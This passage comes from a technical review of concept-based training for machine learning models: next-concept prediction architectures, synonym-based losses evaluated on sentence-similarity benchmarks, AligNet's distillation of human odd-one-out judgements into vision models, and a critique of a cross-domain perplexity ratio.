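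Cao and colleagues also ran fairer comparisons over the first 200 billion tokens, using the same training recipe for every model. NCP-ArchPreview had a clearly lower loss than an ordinary 34-layer model that used the same amount of computation. It nearly matched the loss of a 40-layer model with about as many weights, while using 85% of that model's computation. Adding the concept module, then the residual connections, then the next-concept loss lowered the loss at each step.

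Two smaller models, both based on a 3-billion-weight OLMo with the extra residual connections, allow a comparison at equal compute. The concept module lowered the average loss over 150 billion tokens from 2.3805 to 2.3707, which lowers perplexity by about 1%. In a model with about 1 billion weights, the residual connections alone lowered the loss by 0.032. The two reductions come from different model sizes and stretches of training, but they suggest that the residual connections contribute at least as much as the concept module.

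Cao and colleagues also estimate that NCP-ArchPreview uses computation 1.74 times as efficiently as OLMo-3. The estimate compares the complete architectures, including their residual connections. The largest budget in that test was 10²⁰ operations, about a thirtieth of what each of the 3-billion-weight models used, so applying the figure to the full-sized model is an extrapolation.

None of these figures comes from an outside group. Six of ConceptLM's nine authors also worked on NCP-ArchPreview, so it is a larger test by an overlapping team, not an independent replication. The team has released checkpoints from throughout training, so others could now check the results.

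### Features and sentences as concepts

For CoCoMix, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025, *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*) took the concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another model's hidden state from a small number of active features. Their autoencoder was trained on a finished GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. At each position, they selected the features that most influenced GPT-2's prediction of the correct next token. The new model learns to predict these features, compresses its predictions into a single vector and inserts that vector into the sequence after the token's hidden state.

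A model with 1.38 billion weights trained with CoCoMix matched next-token training while using 21.5% fewer tokens. That saves computation only if CoCoMix uses less than about 27% more computation per token, and the inserted vectors double the number of positions that the later layers process. Tack and colleagues acknowledge that CoCoMix needs more computation than next-token training on the same text. In a shorter run of 20 billion tokens, CoCoMix averaged 49.7% on five tasks, compared with 48.7% for next-token training. A model trained to imitate the small GPT-2's token predictions scored 49.1%, so part of the gain may come simply from having a teacher.

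Large Concept Models use a much bigger unit, the whole sentence. Cao and colleagues describe them as turning each sentence into one vector and predicting the vector of the next. A separate encoder defines the space of sentence vectors, whereas ConceptLM learns its codes together with the language model. Two wordings of one idea can in principle have the same vector, but a sentence usually expresses more than one concept in the everyday sense.

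### Several tokens as one concept

*Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept" to mean a run of tokens that belong together. Llama 3, for example, splits "ribonucleic acid" into "rib", "on", "ucle", "ic" and "acid". Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning (CAFT) trains the model to predict all five tokens from the position before "rib", using four extra output layers, or heads, for the last four. CAFT has no learned codes and doesn't account for synonyms, so a model that predicted "RNA" here would get no credit.

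Earlier attempts to fine-tune models on several tokens at once had done no better than next-token training. Chen and colleagues first train the extra heads on 100,000 prompts with the model's own answers, while the rest of the model stays frozen. During fine-tuning, they multiply the losses of these heads by 0.01 and reduce them further as training goes on. They then discard the heads, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run.

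They tested CAFT on Llama3-8B-Instruct, with 10,000 training examples each for code, mathematics and proteins. These are the results when training updated all the original model's weights:

| Task | Measure | Next-token fine-tuning | CAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | programs that pass all tests | 40.5% | 49.3% |
| Mathematics | correct final answers | 23.7% | 25.2% |
| Hospital summaries | word-sequence overlap with the reference | 32.2 | 33.8 |
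| Molecule design | exact matches | 0.14% | 0.54% |
| Protein design | sequence identity with the reference | 20.3% | 22.1% |

The gain on programming is large, and CAFT also did better with low-rank adapters (45.1% compared with 40.9%). But only the task data was the same in the comparison. CAFT needs extra computation for the heads, and on the last three tasks the heads had an extra pass through the training set beforehand. The averages come from five evaluation runs of each trained model, so they do not show how much results would vary if training were repeated. These results also come only from the method's developers.

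### Attempts to read the codes

Liu and colleagues charted how often ConceptLM used each code in an early experiment with twelve codebooks of 1,024 codes. They report that nearly all codes were in use in every configuration. This rules out a common failure in which most inputs are assigned to a few codes, but it does not show what any code stands for.

Cao and colleagues did not try to interpret the codes of NCP-ArchPreview, but they showed that the codes affect what the model can do. Training only the codebooks and the layers that predict the codes, 17 million weights in total, raised the model's average on two mathematics tests from 30.6% to 34.8%. A low-rank adapter of the same size reached 33.7%. On trivia questions, the adapter did much better, scoring 57.8% compared with 49.5% for codebook training. Cao and colleagues plausibly attribute this to facts being stored in parts of the model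 that codebook training leaves unchanged.

CoCoMix takes its concepts from a more promising source, sparse autoencoders, which aim to separate a hidden state into distinct features. Tack and colleagues claim that a person can inspect the features CoCoMix predicts and steer its output by changing them. But sparsity only limits how many features are active at once, so a sparse feature may not match any idea that people have.

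Chen and colleagues considered a conclusive study of CAFT's internals infeasible, so they examined its outputs instead. They counted multi-token snippets, such as expressions in brackets, in programming problems and treated them as stand-ins for concepts. CAFT's advantage was 11.67 points on problems with more snippets than average and 7.59 points on the rest. This fits their explanation, but problems with many snippets are probably longer, and training a model to predict five tokens ahead might by itself improve its results on long programs.

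A more direct test for ConceptLM or NCP-ArchPreview would be to collect passages that match the same code and ask people what the passages have in common. People might find a pattern in a single code and still not know what the model had predicted for the next four tokens, because each code covers only one segment of the pooled vector (one of 32 in NCP-ArchPreview) and the model works with blends of codes.

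## Do concept-trained language models agree better with human judgements?

Zhang and colleagues found that concept training with a summed loss brought language models slightly closer to people's judgements of sentence similarity, with agreement rising in all nine models they trained. Zheng and Shani tested Conceptizer in much the same way and found that it made no difference on average.

### How the test works

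Tests of semantic textual similarity (STS) start with pairs of sentences that people have rated for how close they are in meaning. One of them, STS-B, has 1,500 pairs from news headlines, image and video captions, and data for research on logical inference. Each pair has a rating between 0 and 1, which the model never sees. Researchers get the model's own score for a pair in three steps:

1. They run each sentence through the model and take the vector that the final layer produces for every token.
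2. They average these vectors into one vector per sentence.
3. They compute the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors.

Researchers check whether the pairs that people rate as more similar also have higher cosines. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of the pairs by human rating with their ranking by cosine. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

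In this small example, with invented numbers, the first sentence of every pair is "This sticker can be placed here".

| Second sentence | Human rating | Human rank | Cosine | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This sticker can be attached here | 0.90 | 1 | 0.91 | 2 |
| You can put the label on this spot | 0.80 | 2 | 0.82 | 3 |
| This sticker can be removed here | 0.30 | 3 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Dinner is ready | 0.00 | 4 | 0.60 | 4 |

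The model ranks the "removed" sentence first because it shares almost all its words with the original. When there are no ties, the formula for n pairs is:

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0, so their squares add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. If training lowered the cosine for "removed" to 0.87, that pair would drop to second place and the correlation would rise to 0.8. Lowering all four cosines by the same amount would not change the correlation, because it depends only on their order. Papers often multiply the correlation by 100, so a gain of one point means a rise of 0.01.

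### Results on nine sets of sentence pairs

Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores over nine STS sets. The table shows their models trained on C4, with concept sets from the embedding method and λ = 1. The last column is the difference between concept training and next-token training on the same text.

| Model | Original model | Next-token training | Concept training | Gain from the concept loss |
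|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.27 | 54.16 | 55.13 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.13 | 53.54 | 54.47 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.54 | 52.49 | 52.94 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 42.50 | 44.19 | 48.49 | 4.30 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45.41 | 46.42 | 48.32 | 1.90 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41.64 | 43.71 | 45.56 | 1.85 |
| Falcon 3 1B | 53.28 | 54.35 | 55.11 | 0.76 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 53.89 | 54.38 | 55.86 | 1.48 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 48.61 | 49.01 | 50.37 | 1.36 |

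The gains average 1.6 points across the nine models, or 1.2 without Qwen 3 1.7B. With concept sets from the prompting method, the average is 1.7. The original models are a less useful baseline because further training on any text can change the scores. Concept-trained models score 2.4 points above the originals on average, but next-token training alone gives 0.9 of those points.

The smallest gains could be noise, even though Zhang and colleagues repeated the C4 training with three random seeds. Next-token training does not use synonyms, so its score should not depend on how the concept sets were built. Yet with next-token training, Qwen 3 8B scored 43.71 in the runs for the embedding method and 43.13 in those for the prompting method, a difference larger than Llama 3.1 8B's gain from concept training. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size in any one model, because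 concept training beat next-token training in all nine models, with both kinds of concept set and on both C4 and OpenWebText, another collection of web pages.

One OpenWebText result distorts the average. Next-token training lowered Qwen 3 8B's score from 41.65 to 30.27. With concept training, the model scored 43.42, which is only 1.8 points above the original model but a gain of 13 points over next-token training. The other eight models gained 1.3 points on average.

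The March version of the paper reported much larger gains over next-token training. In that version, the three Llama models trained on C4 gained 4.8 to 5.7 points on STS-B alone, while in the revised version the same models gained 0.45 to 0.97 points across the nine sets. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two versions differ in their training data, concept sets and tests. The revised figures are the better guide to what the method can do because they cover more models and more tests.

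### What the controls rule out

With λ = 0.25, the randomised-synonym control scored below next-token training in all nine C4 models, by 3.1 points on average with the embedding method's settings. It did far worse at λ = 1, where Qwen 3 1.7B fell to 18.94. The gain from concept training therefore depends on which words are in the sets.

The randomised control is easy to beat because it trains the model to predict the wrong words. In the March version, at λ = 1, it cut the smallest Llama model's accuracy on content words from 31% to 0.25%. This suggests that the random words had replaced the observed word as well as its synonyms. The summed loss mainly raises the probability of the likeliest word in a set, which would usually be the observed word, so accuracy should not have fallen so far if the set had still contained that word. A more demanding control would use words that are related to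 the original but can't replace it, such as "glue" and "label" for "placed". This would show whether a model needs real synonyms or only loosely associated words.

The second control tests whether a special loss is needed. Zhang and colleagues added synonyms to the training text and trained models on it with ordinary next-token prediction. They report that the concept-trained models agreed more closely with people than these models did. For single-token words, this data augmentation amounts to the averaged loss, so the control is the closest there is to a direct comparison of the summed and averaged losses. However, the comparison is confounded because data augmentation also trains the model on the words that follow each synonym.

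The third control, weighted next-token training, emphasises content words but gives no credit for synonyms. Zhang and colleagues compared each concept-trained model with the weighted model whose perplexity over all tokens on C4 was closest, so that neither had lost more general ability than the other. In every case, the weighted model predicted content words better but had lower STS scores. This control is the most informative of the three because concept training improves both content-word prediction and STS scores, and here better content-word prediction alone did not bring the models as close to human ratings.

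Varying λ gives similar results. In the March version, the smallest Llama model scored 57.96 on STS-B with λ = 0 (next-token training), and 59.15, 60.24, 61.12 and 62.74 as λ rose to 1 in steps of 0.25. With random synonyms, it scored 58.26, 56.24, 52.70 and 16.83 over the same steps. Random synonyms at λ = 0.25 therefore scored slightly above next-token training. This effect was stronger on OpenWebText, where they raised the same model's STS-B score by 1.2 points, compared with 1.3 for true synonyms. A small rise on one STS set can therefore come from training that has nothing to do with meaning, so the pattern across many models and sets is better evidence.

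The gain also needs little training. A C4 sequence has about 47 usable content words, but in the revised experiments the Llama models' STS scores levelled off once a single word per sequence received the concept loss. Llama and Falcon scored best when trained on a quarter of the training set, about 2,000 sequences. The training probably makes a small, general change to the model's vectors, so that they reflect synonyms the model had already learned. So few examples could hardly teach it many new ones, and the synonyms used in training came from the model itself.

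### Related words gained more than synonyms

If concept training teaches models about synonyms, scores on tests of synonymy should improve most. The March experiments included three sets of word pairs that can test this. SimLex-999 contains human ratings of how similar two words are, in the sense of being synonyms. MEN and WordSim353 contain ratings of how related two words are, so "wheels" and "car" can score highly although they aren't synonyms. About 50 people rated each pair in SimLex-999, and 13 to 16 rated each pair in WordSim353.

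The table gives Spearman correlations, multiplied by 100, for models trained on C4. Each cell shows the result for next-token training, followed by the result for concept training with λ = 1.

| Model | SimLex-999 (similarity) | WordSim353 (relatedness) | MEN (relatedness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.4 → 16.2 | 22.4 → 26.6 | 31.6 → 38.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.3 → 18.4 | 20.7 → 27.3 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
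| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 → 16.2 | 24.8 → 30.1 | 38.2 → 43.6 |

SimLex-999, the test closest to the training signal, improved least. For the 1B and 8B models, scores peaked at λ = 0.75 and fell at λ = 1, where only the concept loss was used. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exact-word training matters more for this test. They also note that at λ = 1 the March models were trained only on content words, which may have contributed to the fall.

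Another possibility is that the concept sets contain many words that are related to the original without being true synonyms. A loss over such sets would teach the model relatedness and so raise its score on MEN. A third possibility is that the change has little to do with particular words and makes the vectors easier to compare by cosine in general. The word-pair results don't show which explanation is right, but they make it harder to claim that the models have learned a more human sense of which words mean the same thing.

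### Conceptizer shows no average gain

Zheng and Shani also averaged final-layer vectors and tested on nine STS sets, training with three random seeds. Conceptizer scored higher than next-token training in only three of nine models, and the mean difference was almost exactly zero. The largest gain was 0.81 points, for Falcon3 1B (55.92 compared with 55.11), and the largest loss was 1.07 points, for Falcon3 7B (53.10 compared with 54.17). In the two smaller Llama models, every kind of further training lowered the score.

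Conceptizer beat its randomised-synonym control in all nine models, by 1.9 points on average, but next-token training on the same text did equally well. The true synonyms therefore only avoided the harm that random ones caused here. With the randomised control as the only baseline, the method would have appeared to bring models closer to human judgement.

The form of the loss may matter more than sparse supervision in explaining why Zhang and colleagues found a gain and Zheng and Shani didn't. Conceptizer rewards whole concepts, including words that don't fit the sentence, and its retention loss limits how far the model can change elsewhere. Its supervision is also sparse, with a concept target at only about one position in 500. But Zhang and colleagues found a gain with one content word per sequence, or about one position in 200, and Conceptizer trained on far more text. Zheng and Shani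 also started from models already trained to follow instructions. Training the same models on the same text with each loss would show which of these differences matters.

The disagreement at least shows that rewarding synonyms is not enough to raise similarity scores. Conceptizer made synonyms more probable in all nine models, but on average the models scored no higher on similarity than after next-token training.

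### The final layer may favour concept training

A language model computes its output probabilities directly from the final-layer vectors. The vector after "This sticker can be" has to give high scores to likely next words, so it strongly reflects what the model predicts, not only the last input word. Averaging these vectors over a sentence roughly summarises the model's predictions at each point. A concept loss changes those predictions. If it leads a model to predict the same group of synonyms in two sentences where it used to predict different words, the two averages may move closer together, even if the earlier layers' representations of the sentences don't change.

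Several results suggest that the score depends heavily on how the vectors are read. The original Qwen 3 models score 42 to 45, while the original Llama models score about 53, a much larger difference than any concept loss produced on C4. Qwen 3 8B lost 11 points on OpenWebText after next-token training on a small amount of web text, but it is unlikely to have lost that much of its understanding of English. Larger models also tend to score lower. Falcon 3 drops from 53.28 at 1B to 48.61 at 7B, and Llama from 53.27 at 1B to 52.54 at 8B. The larger models probably still contain the information, since the larger Llama model scores higher than the smaller one after contrastive fine-tuning.

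In the March version, Zhang and colleagues argued that small models gain more from concept training because large ones already capture meaning better, and because working with concepts may help a small model use its limited capacity. The revised scores fit this argument poorly. Before concept training, the largest model in each family scores lower on STS than the smallest, so by this measure it has more room to improve. In the C4 table, Llama and Qwen gain less at the largest size than at the smallest, but Falcon gains more.

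Zhang and colleagues also compared the final-layer vectors of individual words. They took a content word from each of 1,000 new sequences and replaced it with each of its synonyms. Their clustering score is the average cosine between words of the same concept minus the average cosine between words of different concepts. In the smallest Llama model trained on C4, the score was 0.45 with next-token training and 0.56 with concept training at λ = 1. It was higher because words from different concepts were further apart, not because synonyms were closer together.

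This does not explain the better STS scores for the 8B model, whose clustering score fell slightly at λ = 1, from 0.62 to 0.61, while its STS-B score rose from 59.7 to 64.6. Repeating the STS test with vectors from several earlier layers would show more directly whether concept training changes how a model represents a sentence or mainly how it prepares its next prediction.

### What sentence similarity leaves out

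Even a perfect STS score would cover only a small part of how people think about meaning. People also sort things into categories and subcategories, and they consider some members more typical than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin as an example of a bird. STS has no ratings of this kind, so a model could rank sentence pairs as people do and still organise animals very differently.

People also decide which details are worth keeping. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compares how language models and people balance compression, which means storing a concept with as little information as possible, against preserving meaning. In the paper's example, someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids". This memory omits the breed and colour, and its main point is the danger to the children, which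 the original sentence never mentioned.

A concept loss built from synonyms doesn't train this kind of abstraction, because it rewards words that leave a sentence's meaning unchanged. The remembered version changes the meaning by dropping some details and adding a judgement. STS ratings don't test this abstraction either, since two people could give the Labrador sentence and its summary the same similarity rating and still disagree about which details mattered.

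*From Tokens to Thoughts* measures category structure directly, using compression and how efficiently a model's vectors are arranged. It presents these measures as a proxy that can show where models and people differ, and acknowledges that they do not capture every aspect of human abstraction or reasoning. Testing concept-trained models this way would still add to STS, because a model that did well on both would have matched people in two quite different ways.

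Similarity ratings also don't measure values, although the March paper's title refers to "Human-Aligned Language Models". People who agree that two sentences mean the same thing can disagree completely about whether the sentences are true or what anyone should do about them.

The concepts in these experiments come from language models, while the ratings come from people. Zhang and colleagues did not train on similarity ratings, so their gain cannot come from imitating the people who rated the test pairs. But training can reinforce a model's mistakes about which words are interchangeable and any stereotypes in its associations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both risks and suggest that synonym sets from human annotators might be more reliable.

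## What happens when human similarity judgements are themselves the training signal?

Concept losses for language models get their synonyms from dictionaries and other models. Some vision researchers have instead trained networks on millions of choices that people made about pictures. The most thorough test of this approach among the studies here is AligNet, a method from Google DeepMind and several German institutes. It brought image models much closer to human judgement and raised their accuracy on several difficult tests, but the human choices explain only part of the gain in accuracy.

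### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two, which implies that those two are the most similar pair. The choice is easy for a cat, a dog and a lorry, but less obvious for a knife, a table and a candelabra. The task doesn't use a rating scale, so differences in how people use such scales don't affect the results.

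The main collection of such choices is THINGS, which has one photograph for each of 1,854 kinds of object and 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. The answers cover less than half a per cent of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets, but each photograph appears in thousands of answers. This is enough to fit a vector to every photograph so that the similarities between vectors predict people's choices, including for triplets nobody has seen.

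In the test, a neural network computes the similarity of each of the three pairs of images and picks the image outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and the best possible score is about 67% because people often disagree with one another. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because they rely on background colour and texture.

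### Better classifiers are not more human-like

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found almost no relationship between how accurately vision models classify images and how well they agree with people. Across a wide range of models, the correlation between odd-one-out accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 0.099.

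The next comparisons varied one factor at a time. Networks with the same architecture but different training objectives differed substantially in how well they matched human similarity judgements. When the objective was the same, networks with different architectures scored about the same, even though their ImageNet accuracy varied a lot. Making a model larger did not consistently improve the match. Models trained on images with captions, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, did better.

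This is a good reason to try changing the objective. The same paper also found, in a simple experiment, that a linear transformation of a network's vectors, fitted to some THINGS choices, improved agreement with people on photographs it had not been fitted to and on two other sets of human judgements. However, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reported that vectors that matched people better could become less useful for other tasks. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes the remedy, a second loss that preserved the network's original local structure, meaning which images lie close together.

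### How AligNet turns human choices into training data

AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) presented in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, works in three steps:

1. **Fit a teacher to people.** The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model that learned to match images with their captions. Its weights stay frozen, and training fits only a linear transformation of its output vectors, x′ = Wx + b, to the THINGS choices. A penalty keeps W close to a matrix that merely rescales the vectors, which protects the local structure. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
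2. **Label new images.** A clustering program sorts ImageNet's 1.28 million training images into 500 groups by their transformed vectors. AligNet then draws 10 million triplets, each with two images from one group and one from another, and the teacher gives a probability that each pair is the most similar.
3. **Train a student.** Another vision model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, a procedure called distillation. All of the student's weights can change.

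A teacher model, rather than people, judges all 10 million triplets. The ImageNet images are ordinary photographs and only the labels are synthetic, although The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable* calls the images synthetic. The teacher is necessary because THINGS has so few images. Students trained directly on THINGS almost always had lower accuracy on ImageNet from one example per class than the untouched model.

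For one triplet, with p for the teacher's probability and q for the student's, the loss is:

triplet loss = Σ p × log(p / q), summed over the three pairs

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. AligNet divides each pair's similarity by a constant (1 for the teacher and 100 for the student), then converts the results to probabilities in the same way as a language model's logits. The full objective averages this loss over many triplets and adds a penalty for moving the student's weights:

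total loss = average triplet loss + λ × (squared distance from the original weights)

In an invented example, the similarities for the fox, the starfish and the cat are 3, 1 and 1 in the teacher and 100, 200 and 100 in the student.

| Pair | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox and cat | 0.79 | 0.21 | +0.58 |
| fox and starfish | 0.11 | 0.58 | −0.47 |
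| cat and starfish | 0.11 | 0.21 | −0.11 |

The loss is 0.78. The push is p − q, so training moves the fox and the cat together and the starfish away from both. If the target were "the starfish is the odd one out", the first push would be +0.79, and training would continue until the student was certain. With the teacher's probabilities as the target, training stops when the student's probability for that answer reaches 79%. This difference matters for triplets on which people disagree. To train the teacher to reflect such disagreement, Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a statistical model that estimates, from the THINGS answers, how likely people are to choose each pair.

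### Agreement at three levels of abstraction

THINGS mostly tests broad distinctions, because its triplets contain three different kinds of object. The researchers therefore collected a new set of judgements, called Levels, using three types of triplet. Coarse triplets show objects from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet. The researchers recruited 508 people online and kept 473, excluding those who failed attention checks, missed too many questions or did not finish.

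The full results are in the supplement to the 2024 preprint of the same title by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues. The table averages them over five students that share one architecture, the base-sized Vision Transformer (ViT-B), but differ in training: an ImageNet classifier, a captioning model (CapPa), two models trained without labels (DINOv1 and DINOv2) and a small SigLIP. The "ordinary teacher" is SigLIP-So400m without the transformation fitted to human choices.

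| Triplets | Original students | After distillation from the ordinary teacher | After AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 47.2% | 53.3% | 67.3% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 53.9% | 57.3% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Class-boundary | 84.2% | 90.8% | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The human choices account for about 14 of the 20 points gained on coarse triplets, but only 3 of the 9 gained at class boundaries. The students therefore learned from these choices mostly how broad categories relate, which THINGS also measures.

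AligNet's scores exceed the agreement between people on two of the three levels, but this doesn't mean the models are better than people at the task. The last column shows how often one person matched the majority of the other four, while the models were scored against the majority of all five. A model that predicts the typical answer can beat most individuals on this measure, since each person sometimes departs from that answer.

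The gains extended to judgements collected in other ways. In one earlier experiment, people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar objects were close together. The ImageNet classifier's correlation with these arrangements was 0.06 before training, 0.44 after distillation from the ordinary teacher and 0.75 after AligNet.

The classifier's starting score may understate its agreement with human judgements, however, because AligNet's researchers took its vectors from the layer before the class scores. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that for classifiers trained with the usual loss, the class scores matched human choices better than that earlier layer did. The best layer can also vary with the model and task. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that agreement peaked in the final layer of convolutional networks but in the middle layers of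 Vision Transformers trained on images with text.

For some student models, the new training added little to their agreement with people on broad categories. Fitting the linear transformation directly to the small SigLIP's vectors, without changing the model, gave 68.2% on coarse triplets, compared with 68.5% for AligNet. The transformation did slightly better than AligNet for the captioning model but much worse for the ImageNet classifier (41.0% compared with 67.7%), presumably because the classifier's original vectors contained less information about broad categories.

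### Uncertainty and response times

People take longer over difficult triplets. The median response in Levels took 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets and 3.3 seconds for coarse ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues checked whether the models were also less certain about the triplets that took people longer. They measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal.

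For the original models, the correlation with response time was between −0.01 and 0.18 on coarse triplets. The article reports 0.48 to 0.51 after AligNet, whereas the supplement reports correlations close to 0.4 for coarse triplets and close to 0.5 for those at class boundaries. The improvement is large in either case, and AligNet beat distillation from the ordinary teacher for every model and type of triplet.

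Calling this better calibration, as is sometimes done, is inaccurate because a well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, and odd-one-out triplets have no right answer. Response time is also only a rough guide to uncertainty, since its correlation with how much people disagreed was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each type of triplet.

### Accuracy on new tasks and harder images

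To find out whether the new vectors were useful, the researchers froze each model and trained a simple linear classifier on its output.

With one labelled example per class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 model-dataset combinations. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. Larger models gained more. With ten examples per class, accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points for a small ImageNet classifier, 6.3 for a base-sized one and 8.3 for a large one.

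The BREEDS tests measure how well a classifier performs when the kinds of object within a class change. For example, it might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet improved every model on all four tests. But BREEDS and AligNet both use ImageNet images, so the AligNet training probably included poodles, along with a signal that placed them near other dogs. Only the linear classifier on top was trained without them. The result is useful, but it doesn't show that the models would cope with kinds of object missing from all their training data.

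ImageNet-A is a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. Accuracy on it rose for every model in the main comparison. The gain of 9.5 percentage points cited in press reports is correct, but it is the maximum, and the supplement gives an average of 5.6 points. The photographs haven't been altered to cause errors, so although they are sometimes called adversarial, the result doesn't measure robustness to adversarial perturbations.

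The evidence is weak for the article's claim that AligNet's gains in robustness are comparable to those of the best methods designed for the purpose. In the supplement's comparison on ImageNet-A, an ordinary ViT-B scores 11.3%, one trained on adversarial perturbations 8.8% and one with AligNet 15.2%. AligNet does better than adversarial training, which lowers the score, but a ViT-B trained to fill in missing parts of images reaches 37.4%. The comparison also takes its baselines from an earlier survey, and some of them don't seem to be on the same scale. On ImageNet-C, a set of blurred and noisy images, it lists 34.3% for the ordinary model and 72.3% with AligNet, although the average gain on that dataset in the researchers' own before-and-after tests was only 1.8 points.

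### Human structure or extra distillation?

AligNet's student learns from a larger and stronger model, sees ImageNet images again and trains on carefully chosen triplets. Any of these changes could improve accuracy even without the human judgements.

The best control uses the ordinary teacher and omits only the human choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared AligNet with this control on one-example accuracy for ten models and eleven datasets. AligNet was better in 80 of the 110 cases, and the overall difference was statistically significant. But this difference was much smaller than the one between AligNet and the original models, and they attribute the gains in large part to the teacher and the distillation method. The choice of triplets also mattered, since students trained on random triplets did consistently and substantially worse.

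For BREEDS and ImageNet-A, the supplement compares AligNet with the original models but not with students of the ordinary teacher. The robustness gains could therefore also come mostly from distillation. One result on BREEDS is evidence against this. Fine-tuning SigLIP-So400m on labels it had produced itself improved it slightly on all four tests, and it could not have learned this from a stronger model. But it also trained further on ImageNet images in groups, which might have helped even without the human choices.

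Human similarity structure plausibly helps by bringing images from the same broad category closer together. In the original ImageNet classifier, lizards lie close to some plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background. After AligNet they lie closer to other animals, so a single picture of a lizard becomes a better example of "animal". To test whether people agreed with such changes, the researchers asked 49 people to rate the similarity of the 200 pairs of same-class images on which AligNet and the ordinary teacher's student disagreed most. All 49 gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet treated as more similar. But the researchers had told them to ignore superficial visual features, which favoured the model trained on meaning.

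Agreement with people is not enough for good generalisation. A network trained from random weights on AligNet's triplets alone came close to the other students on THINGS and roughly matched them on two of the BREEDS tests. But it reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one example per class, compared with 56% for the small SigLIP. It had learned how broad categories relate, but not enough detail to tell 1,000 classes apart.

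Even a clear win over the ordinary teacher would not show that the structure has to come from people. WordNet already sorts ImageNet's classes into a hierarchy. A teacher fitted to that hierarchy, with the same triplets and the same amount of training, would show whether millions of human choices add anything beyond it.

### Where alignment does not help

Models that are already strong gain less. SigLIP got slightly worse on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The effect on its successor, SigLIP2, was negligible or harmful on these and similar tests, although SigLIP2 still improved on most of the one-example and BREEDS tests. If this pattern holds, AligNet's benefits may shrink as the original models improve.

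The benefit of the human signal is also uneven. On human similarity ratings for images within a single category, AligNet clearly improved agreement for animals and cars but not for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suggest this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. DINOv1 was already the best model on the fine triplets in Levels, and its score stayed at 62.9% after AligNet training. It became slightly worse on a test of how people perceive distortions in small image patches.

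The training target also averages over people, although Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity can depend on context and vary between individuals and cultures. A cook might group a knife with a chopping board, while a museum curator might group it with a sword. AligNet gives each pair of images one fixed similarity, so it cannot represent both groupings. The researchers also note that human judgements contain mistakes and contradictions, some of which a technical system may be better off without.

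## Does concept training keep a network accurate when the data change?

Concept training has made image classifiers more accurate on unfamiliar pictures, but most of the improvement seems to come from teaching them to ignore backgrounds. The evidence for language models is weaker. The results depend on the training text and on how researchers measure success, and the study with the strongest claim used a measure that can make a bad model look robust.

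### A ratio that can reward a bad model

Iyer and colleagues trained models on YouTube comments, news abstracts, scientific abstracts or a mixture of the three, and tested every model on all four kinds of text. They measured how well a model copes with unfamiliar text by a ratio:

cross-domain ratio = perplexity of a model trained on other text / perplexity of the matching model trained on the test domain

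For example, an ordinary model trained on news had a perplexity of 244.6 on YouTube comments, while one trained on YouTube comments had 184.4. The ratio is 1.33, so training on news instead of comments raised perplexity by a third. Lower ratios are better. Dividing the two perplexities adjusts for some kinds of text being harder to predict than others.

However, the ratio also falls when the model in the denominator is bad. The synonym loss gives an extreme example. For concept-trained models, the ratio uses concept perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss over all the synonyms instead of the loss on the next word. The model trained on the mixture had a concept perplexity of 269.3 on the mixture, and the one trained only on YouTube comments had 4.1. The ratio is 0.015 because training on the mixture had gone wrong, not because the YouTube model transferred well. The YouTube model's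 perplexity on the actual next word in the mixture was 1,676, about eight times the 210 of an ordinary model trained on the same comments.

The paper names the best model for twelve pairs of training and test text. Concept-trained models are best for ten pairs, and an ordinary model is best for the other two, both of which use scientific abstracts as the test text. Those two results mean little, because the ordinary model trained on scientific abstracts had a perplexity of 554 on such abstracts, worse than the 171 of the model trained on YouTube comments. Almost any model would compare well with it.

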